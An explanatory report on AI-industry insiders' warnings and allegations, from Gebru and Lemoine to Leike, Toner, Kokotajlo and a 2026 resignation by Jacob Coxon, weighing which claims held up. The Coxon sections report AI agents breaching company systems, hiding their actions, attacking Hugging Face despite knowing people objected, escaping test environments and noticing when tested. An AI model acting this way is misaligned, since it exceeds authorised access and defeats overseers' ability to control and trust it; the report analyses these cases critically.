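Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both sides' emails. Gebru told colleagues that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comments before a senior manager ordered her to withdraw it, and that nobody would tell her who had objected. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had resigned. She had said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone the managers had consulted.

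The two accounts overlap a good deal. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she came back. The dispute is about whether a conditional offer to leave amounts to a resignation, and no court has ruled on it. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that she "left Google unhappily". Critics quoted by The Next Web mocked this as a strange way to say "fired".

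Three weeks later, new reporting supported Gebru's broader complaint that Google controlled what its researchers could say about its technology. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported, based on internal documents, that the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The topics included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). These documents make Gebru's account more plausible, though they don't show why Google rejected her paper.

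Dean's scientific objections had some merit. The draft drew on an estimate that developing one language model had released 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Google researchers, including Dean, recalculated this in 2021 and got about 3 tons. The argument about wasted investment also looks weak in hindsight, since language models became the most capable AI systems. The warning about deception has proved much more accurate.

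The paper appeared in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the paper's fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. She had led the team with Gebru, and Google had fired her too.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was sentient, or able to feel. Google had asked him to test it for prejudice. When he asked it about religion, it replied that it had a soul.

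Lemoine published a transcript as evidence. He had combined several sessions and edited his own questions to make them easier to read. In an internal document, summarised by 9to5Google, he gave three reasons for his view: that LaMDA used language more creatively than any earlier system, that it had feelings and subjective experiences, and that it wanted to tell readers about its rich inner life.

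The last two reasons relied on what LaMDA had written about itself. But Google had trained LaMDA on human conversations, which are full of people describing their feelings, so one would expect even a system that felt nothing to write similar sentences. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found almost no disagreement about this among the well-known researchers who commented. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the field, called the claim that LaMDA was sentient "nonsense on stilts".

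Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had reached Lemoine's conclusion. It suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him the next month. ABC7 reported that the company called his claims "wholly unfounded".

Since there is no accepted test for sentience, nobody has proved that LaMDA lacked it. Some experts took the general possibility seriously, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written that February that the largest models might be "slightly conscious". But Lemoine's evidence gave little reason to believe this of LaMDA, and despite his job, it was much the same as what anyone who chatted with LaMDA would have seen. In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he said he had never had access to the parts of the system that might reveal what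 was happening when it claimed to meditate.

Kahn thought the story would have received less attention if Google had not already pushed out Gebru and Mitchell.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, and he worked at Google for a decade. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he had left so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. Dean replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

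That October, Hinton took his warning to the much larger audience of "60 Minutes". He said that AI might be able to reason better than people within five years and might escape human control by rewriting its own code.

Hinton offered no documents because he was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. His audience had to rely on his judgement as a scientist, which did not depend on inside knowledge of Google. Leaving Google did make him more credible in one respect, since he no longer had a financial reason to protect or promote its products.

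### Jan Leike and OpenAI's safety teams

A year later, OpenAI had become the main source of insider testimony. Jan Leike and Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024, but only Leike criticised the company. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also noted that OpenAI had dissolved the team and planned to fold its work into other research.

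Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This was the easiest part of his account to check, because OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment over four years. Within days of his resignation, Fortune cited about half a dozen people who said the team had never received that share. OpenAI has not published usage records that would show whether it did.

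In response, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do", but he did not admit any specific failure.

It is partly a matter of judgement whether safety had lost out to products. OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-4o, days before Leike resigned, and had let the launch date limit the time for safety tests. But in an article carried by the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said managers had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team had also rehearsed the tests and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on human evaluators.

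More safety staff left over the following months. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the risks of human-level AI were gone. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, later testified in court that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, which studied those risks. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI offered team members a chance to find other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

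These departures and closures fit Leike's description but don't prove it, because a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, as OpenAI said it would do with Superalignment.

### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in November 2023, could describe decisions that few employees saw. The board said at the time only that he had not been consistently candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

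She gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), she said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had failed to tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had several times misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. When they questioned him, she said, he always had an innocent-sounding explanation.

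OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety had not motivated it. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. In The Economist, Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, played down the launch of ChatGPT, writing that it had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. This doesn't contradict Toner's claim that the board learned of the launch from Twitter, and the law firm's finding about the board's motives doesn't show whether Altman had kept it informed.

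Official filings confirmed that Altman had owned the fund. OpenAI called this temporary and transferred control in 2024. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that the fund was worth $175 million and that its ownership surprised the board. As an example of the safety problem, it says that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and that Toner later found the committee had approved only one. The committee's records could prove or disprove this, but OpenAI has not released them.

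In 2026 several people testified under oath about Altman at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy.

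Some of these witnesses had reasons to favour Musk or to want OpenAI to lose. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023, and Sutskever had signed a letter supporting his return, so it is hard to dismiss their criticism as simple hostility. Sutskever's memo, written before Musk sued, shows that a senior colleague was already accusing Altman of lying, but it doesn't prove that the accusation was true.

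The jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Miami Herald noted that jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner on security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been fired for raising concerns about security. The blogger thezvi summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8*.

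Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research. He said he sent it to board members after a major security incident, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, someone told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

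OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed the confidential parts and that such sharing was normal at the company. The firing came shortly before he was due to receive nearly $1 million in equity. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused.

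In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives had told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no links to a foreign government.

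The report showed that OpenAI had suffered a serious breach and kept it from the public, but it may not have confirmed Aschenbrenner's story. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined the company, whereas he described an incident after he had written his memo. If both statements are accurate, they concern separate incidents, and the second has never become public. OpenAI also denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Its records of the decision might show who is right, but neither side has published them.

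### The GPT-4 test in India

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo made a claim that looked weak at first. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo said that after users reported strange behaviour, the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

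Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard from others. In the article, which the NZ Herald also carried, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the claim and said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

There was already some evidence of problems with the test. In November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested the chatbot in India. These reports did not show which model Sydney was using.

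Microsoft has since reversed its denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Madhyamam also summarised a New Yorker investigation, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the safety board. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

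Microsoft's admission confirms that it used GPT-4. The claim that approval was missing rests on journalists' interviews and documents, and Hagey's reporting supports it. Together, these sources are good evidence for the central part of Kokotajlo's claim.

The case also gives reason to be wary of company statements. Microsoft's specific denial was wrong, and another of its statements was misleading in a less obvious way. Microsoft told the British government, in a description of its safety policies, that it and OpenAI had used their joint review process for GPT-4. That may be true of the public release in 2023, but a reader would not have guessed that Microsoft had already tried the model on people in India.

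### William Saunders and the Titanic

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. That July he told the Big Technology Podcast that he had quit because he did not want to work on "the Titanic of AI". He had hoped that OpenAI would resemble the Apollo programme, which took enormous risks but prepared carefully for failures. Instead, he thought its leaders were behaving like the Titanic's builders, who believed the ship could not sink and provided too few lifeboats.

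Saunders said a disaster might involve a future model carrying out a large cyberattack, manipulating many people or helping someone make a biological weapon. He wanted OpenAI to delay releases when necessary to give its researchers more time to look for dangers.

The comparison was hard to check. OpenAI could point to its safety tests as lifeboats, and Saunders could reply that there were too few. Only a disaster would show that he was right, and even years without one might be due to luck. That September, he made a more concrete allegation to a Senate committee, that security gaps had left OpenAI's most advanced models open to theft by its own engineers. An audit from that period could test this claim, but OpenAI has not published one.

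### Suchir Balaji on copyright

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for almost four years and helped gather the internet text used to train its models. In October 2024 he told the New York Times that training on copyrighted work without permission broke the law, and that the resulting products were damaging the businesses whose writing they were trained on.

OpenAI acknowledged using copyrighted material, so Balaji did not need a leaked document to establish the basic facts. The company said that it trained on publicly available data and that American law allowed this as "fair use", an exception for some unlicensed copying. Balaji replied in an essay on his website that went through the four factors courts consider. He gave particular weight to the effect on the market for the original work, and argued that a chatbot can replace the websites it was trained on.

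Working at OpenAI gave Balaji knowledge of the data but no special authority on copyright law. He died in November 2024, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his family disputes.

American judges have since disagreed about Balaji's argument. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta that month because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, for much the same reason Balaji had given. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics under German law, which has no general fair use exception. By the end of 2025 no American court had decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

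### Steven Adler and the OpenAI Files

Steven Adler, who had led research on product safety at OpenAI, announced on X in January 2025 that he had left after four years and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He called the race to human-level AI a very risky gamble and said no lab knew how to make such systems reliably pursue their developers' intended aims.

Adler's posts were mainly about the industry's incentives. He argued that even a developer that wanted to be careful might speed up for fear of losing to a less careful rival. This was a warning rather than an allegation of misconduct. His statement that nobody had solved alignment was easier to assess. Few of the companies would have disagreed, since they all still employed people to work on the problem.

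In June 2025 two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled many earlier complaints in the "OpenAI Files", drawing on lawsuits, social media posts, open letters and press reports. Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of the material. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

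The collection made it easier to see how many senior people had criticised Altman. Murati had told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with him leading the company to human-level AI. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left to found Anthropic, had described his tactics as "gaslighting", according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao. But a collection can make evidence look stronger than it is, because readers may count a complaint again each time another outlet repeats it. The sworn testimony of 2026 was stronger evidence, because several witnesses described what they had seen themselves and lawyers could question them about it.

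### Which claims held up

The table sorts the main allegations by what was known in December 2026. Some disputed claims have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Result | Allegation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by documents or admission | OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity (Kokotajlo) | The contracts and OpenAI's apology |
| Confirmed by documents or admission | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release (Kokotajlo) | Microsoft's admission, after a denial |
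| Confirmed by documents or admission | Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund (Toner) | Official filings |
| Confirmed by documents or admission | Google pressed researchers to soften criticism of its technology (Gebru) | Internal messages and web pages |
| Disputed | Google fired Gebru | Google says she resigned |
| Disputed | Safety lost out to products at OpenAI (Leike) | Team closures and former staff support him; OpenAI defends its record |
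| Disputed | Altman kept the board uninformed and misled it (Toner) | Sworn testimony supports her; Altman denies dishonesty |
| Disputed | OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over his security memo | OpenAI denies it |
| Disputed | OpenAI's training broke copyright law (Balaji) | Courts have reached different conclusions in related cases |
| Rejected | LaMDA was sentient (Lemoine) | Google and nearly all the experts who commented |
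| Not yet testable | AI could escape human control (Hinton) | A forecast |
| Not yet testable | OpenAI is heading for a disaster (Saunders) | A forecast |
| Not yet testable | The race to human-level AI is a very risky gamble (Adler) | A judgement about future risk |

All the confirmed claims are about conduct, and they were narrow enough that a contract, a filing or a company's own admission could settle them. The disputed claims about conduct tend to involve someone's motives, such as why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, or a judgement about how much safety work is enough.

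Insiders seldom supplied the decisive proof, which came more often from reporters who obtained internal documents or from a company that changed its story. So an unsupported allegation can still be valuable if it helps others work out where to look. But the table probably makes insiders look more reliable than a complete list would, because reporters tend to return to claims that turn out to be true, while false ones may be forgotten.

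### How the dated forecasts stand

Four insiders attached dates to their predictions about AI. None of the deadlines had clearly passed by December 2026.

Kokotajlo said in June 2024 that there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do anything a human can, by 2027. He had earlier expected it around 2050. He was speaking of a date about three years away, which suggests he meant some time in 2027. If he meant before the year began, only weeks remained when this report was written. Aschenbrenner also wrote in June 2024 that AI might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Saunders told the Senate that September that human-level AI could arrive in as little as three years. Hinton suggested on "60 Minutes" that AI might reason better than people within five years, a period that ends in October 2028.

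These dates look more reasonable now than they did to many critics in 2024. AI systems can now complete long programming jobs and do original mathematics, and developers use them in their own research. Aschenbrenner's forecast is the closest to coming true, because it requires AI to do only one kind of job. Kokotajlo's is much more demanding, and no existing system meets it. Whether Hinton has already been proved right depends on the kind of reasoning, because AI outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks but still makes basic mistakes at others.

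The forecasters' records are mixed. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025, when he admitted that he had spoken too broadly. Kokotajlo has done better. In a 2021 essay, published before he joined OpenAI, he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American limits on AI chip exports.

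Kokotajlo's forecast will be hard to judge even after 2027, because he gave the event a 50% chance, which is consistent with either outcome. His estimate of a 70% chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity had no deadline. He has continued to make the underlying argument on television, saying in GZERO Media's *An OpenAI insider warns of the reckless race to AI dominance* that companies were too focused on beating one another and were dangerously unprepared.

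## What did Jacob Coxon say in September 2026, and where did he say it?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, quickly became famous when he gave much the same warning about advanced AI that Hinton and Kokotajlo had been giving the public for years. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

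Coxon did pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. ABC News called him a former safety researcher in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). This is misleading because pretraining researchers work mainly on making models more capable. Coxon could describe from experience how his colleagues talked about risk and their competitors, but he probably saw less of the work done by teams that test models for danger or investigate incidents.

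### The incidents that summer

Coxon resigned after a summer in which AI systems repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised. Many of them were agents, which carry out tasks on their own and sometimes work in large groups. In June OpenAI acknowledged a "significant security incident" in which its agents breached the company's internal systems and hid what they were doing, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company.

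NPR (2026) reported that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue over several months. Transcripts from the Hugging Face attack indicated that the agents understood they were acting against people's wishes. Independent researchers also accused OpenAI of not disclosing other incidents.

Anthropic also reported problems. According to Fortune (2026), both companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had left testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

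By early September, some of the industry's leaders also sounded alarmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning the day before Coxon's. The previous week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until Congress set up federal regulation.

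### Seven posts on X

Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted anything. Late on Tuesday, September 8, he announced his resignation on X and followed with six more posts. The posts read as a single argument but contain several claims that need different kinds of support.

Coxon's main charge was that both OpenAI and Anthropic were irresponsibly rushing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". A self-improving system would do the research needed to build a better version of itself, and that version could then do the same. Coxon expected systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. His claim that the companies are rushing concerns what they are doing now, and other insiders have described it in similar terms, but his account of what future systems could do is a forecast.

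He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Other employees could confirm or deny the first claim, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's senior researchers quickly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but that period runs to 2036, so his figure does not confirm Coxon's date of 2030. Both researchers lead work on safety, and people who choose such jobs may worry more than the average employee.

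Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out. Both companies' planned share listings may provide better evidence. Fortune (2026) noted that each company would have to describe its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in a prospectus for investors. Executives have more reason to be careful there than in a press interview, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

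Coxon then explained why people would build something they feared. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was describing other people's motives at two large companies, one of which he had known for only four months.

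In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He told the *Journal* that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

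Coxon's last claim was about who should decide whether to enter the "endgame" of AI development. He called entering it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (the chat service staff use at work). He argued that trying to solve alignment in a hurry would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed. Leaked documents could not settle this question, since someone could accept his account of both companies and still prefer that a careful private developer reach superintelligence before a careless one.

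Coxon was more hopeful about remedies. He thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American developers to agree on a slower pace. He thought preventing a global race might take more drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

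Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had neither told the public what to do nor suggested new legislation. This is a little unfair, since a temporary ban would presumably need a law or a treaty. But Coxon gave no details of how one would work, who would enforce it or when it would end.

### More than 150 million views

The posts had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of September 10, according to Forlini. Other outlets published lower figures, mostly because they counted earlier. On the evening of September 9, PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views and Axios more than 115 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can generate several views, so the number of people who read the posts was certainly smaller.

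Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found that people more senior than Coxon had said the same thing at least four times since 2023. Coxon told *Wired* that his posts spread further because they came soon after the incidents. Forlini agreed that the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. She also pointed to public worry about jobs and data centres, and to how quickly Hubinger had agreed with Coxon. These explanations are plausible, but they came within days of the event and nobody had tested them.

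### Nine days of interviews

Coxon spent Wednesday, September 9, talking to reporters. In the Axios interview, he admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners" and might oversee its models less thoroughly. So when he wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, he meant that it was wrong to take part in the race at all. A reader who saw only his posts could easily have assumed that he had watched the company break its own safety rules.

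He also told Axios that fear of competitors sometimes went too far inside the companies, and that what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. He said that models now recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, and that staff deal with this every day. If he is right, a model might behave well in a test only because it has noticed the test, which is a serious problem for developers.

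The same day, Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that people did not yet have to worry about AI wiping out the world, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) reported that he told *Wired* this was "crunch time for humanity" but that he was worried about future systems rather than today's.

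The timing was less clear. Coxon had told the *Journal* that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. That is three years earlier than the date in his posts, but the two dates are compatible because people might lose control of AI well before it killed anyone. Like the earlier insiders' forecasts, this one is hard to refute because Coxon said only that it "could" happen.

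*Time* asked Coxon about the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had accused him of "doomer posting". He called the word "doomer" "kind of insane", because anyone could look at what the companies' chief executives had said in public. This was a good answer to the charge that he was exaggerating, but it makes his claim that executives tone down their public statements less important. If those statements are already alarming enough to make his case, his evidence about private conversations adds only that executives are more afraid than they sound in public, and outsiders cannot measure by how much.

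On Thursday, September 10, Coxon gave his first long interview, to the broadcaster Megyn Kelly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on Kelly's website, covers the interview, in which she asked about his political motives and any link to Sanders's bill. The question about the bill was reasonable, because the bill and Coxon's posts appeared within about a week of each other and both raised the idea of a temporary halt. But the posts did not mention the bill, and they gave voluntary agreements between companies as much weight as a ban.

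Two national broadcasters also carried interviews with him that day. Scott Detrow spoke to him on public radio for *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026). In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), Coxon said AI development "doesn't look that different" from "Terminator" or other science fiction films. The comparison was familiar to viewers, but it suggested killer robots, while his posts had described software that hacks computers and gathers power.

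On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Coxon told George Stephanopoulos on ABC's "This Week" the next day that this was a substantial step towards what he wanted. He said he had not been hoping for a big response to his posts and found the scale of it "exceptionally surprising". That is a little hard to reconcile with giving a national newspaper an exclusive beforehand, although he may have hoped for coverage without expecting 150 million views.

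Stephanopoulos also asked whether people inside the companies increasingly felt that the technology was getting harder to control. Coxon replied that staff were too busy to think about the risks constantly, but that the subject had come up more and more in recent months. He guessed that people anywhere in the company would have a conversation about the big risks about twice a week. That estimate is one of the most specific things he said about either employer, though it doesn't address whether staff were losing control of their models.

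On September 17 Coxon appeared on PBS with Geoff Bennett. He had been the subject of the news himself nine days earlier, but this time he was commenting on an announcement by OpenAI, which had found six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Coxon could explain why such cases worried him, but because he had left OpenAI months earlier, he could not say how the company had handled the announcement.

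### The equity he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He was responding to a common suspicion that AI companies and their staff talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. The suspicion was especially relevant to Anthropic's employees because the company was about to sell shares to the public.

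He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in its success. His remarks were unlikely to help that interest, since he accused the company of recklessness and said its staff were less serious about the risks than Anthropic's.

Coxon lost his shares by resigning early, and under the six-month rule he would have lost them even if he had said nothing. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity he had already earned because he would not promise to keep quiet. Coxon's loss is therefore good evidence that he was serious about leaving, but weaker evidence for what he said about the companies.

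He may also benefit from the attention. He told *Wired* that he might write independent commentary or take a job at an organisation that audits AI companies, and he spoke admiringly of "AI 2027", a fictional account of the coming years that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Gizmodo remarked that he would have more choices than he did a week earlier. The possible benefit is a weak reason to doubt him, because a 27-year-old with three years at OpenAI and Anthropic already had excellent prospects, and he could not have counted on becoming famous.

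### A witness without documents

Axios and Kelly's website called Coxon a whistleblower in their headlines. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, disagreed. Forlini quoted him as saying that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about either company's practices and was talking about broad ideas rather than wrongdoing. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of leaders ignoring a warning sign. Coxon had produced none of these, and he had not named any project that should be shut down or any executive who should resign.

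Coxon described the beliefs and working culture firsthand. He reported how often people discussed the risks, how they justified carrying on, and that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the companies. This is real evidence that someone who had never worked there could not have given, but it relies on one man's memory of conversations. He might have spent his time with unusually worried colleagues, or remembered the alarming conversations better than the dull ones.

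Documents would have let the public examine Coxon's claims more closely. When Haugen disclosed Facebook's research, the company had to argue about what its own figures meant. Coxon's account contained nothing specific for OpenAI or Anthropic to confirm or deny, and at first neither company responded to NPR. Lorenz argued that such vagueness would spread fear and lead to "terrible policy", because nobody could correct negligence that Coxon had not described.

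Speaking in general terms would have kept Coxon from breaching any confidentiality agreement, and the law would have given him little protection if he had breached one on television. Forlini suggested that speaking this way might also encourage others to come forward, since they would not feel they had to bring proof.

Axios called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. That is a fair reason to take insiders seriously in general, but it supports Coxon's posts less because they did not describe what any unreleased model could do.

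### Can developers control their models?

Coxon argued that developers do not understand their models well enough to control them reliably, and that this will become disastrous once the models can improve themselves. Public evidence other than his own testimony supports him on current systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach. In documents described by Open Magazine, Anthropic acknowledged that recent incidents had exposed weaknesses in its safeguards, and said it had expanded its security, monitoring and containment work.

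The Hugging Face transcripts that NPR described suggest that the agents knew people would object and went ahead anyway, so a developer could not prevent such attacks just by teaching models what people object to. It would also be hard to confirm that any other remedy had worked if models recognise when they are being tested, as Coxon told Axios they do.

But a list of incidents doesn't show how rare they are. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied sceptically to Coxon and Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, citing OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records of its coding agents at work as evidence against the idea that developers are losing control. Large samples like this are a useful corrective, since a thousand rogue agents would be a small fraction of those in use. How reassuring that is depends on how much damage a single failure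 can do. A company can tolerate one failure in a million from an agent that fixes bugs, but perhaps not from one that could break into a power grid.

The incidents can't show whether Coxon's forecast is right. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger of superintelligence but judged the risk from present models to be low, and Coxon himself told Cooper that the world was not yet in danger. His prediction would come true only if failures of control persisted in systems too capable for people to stop, and by his own account nobody has built such a system.

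## How does an insider's account change what the debate is about, and how much should it persuade?

Coxon released no documents, yet his posts set off a political argument about whether AI might wipe out humanity. An insider can change what a debate is about without adding new facts. Communication scholars call this framing, and their work helps explain why people who agree that AI companies are behaving badly can want different laws. How much the public should believe an insider is a separate question, which depends on what the insider was in a position to know.

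### What a frame contains

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A complete frame consists of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Journalists treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression as atheistic, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

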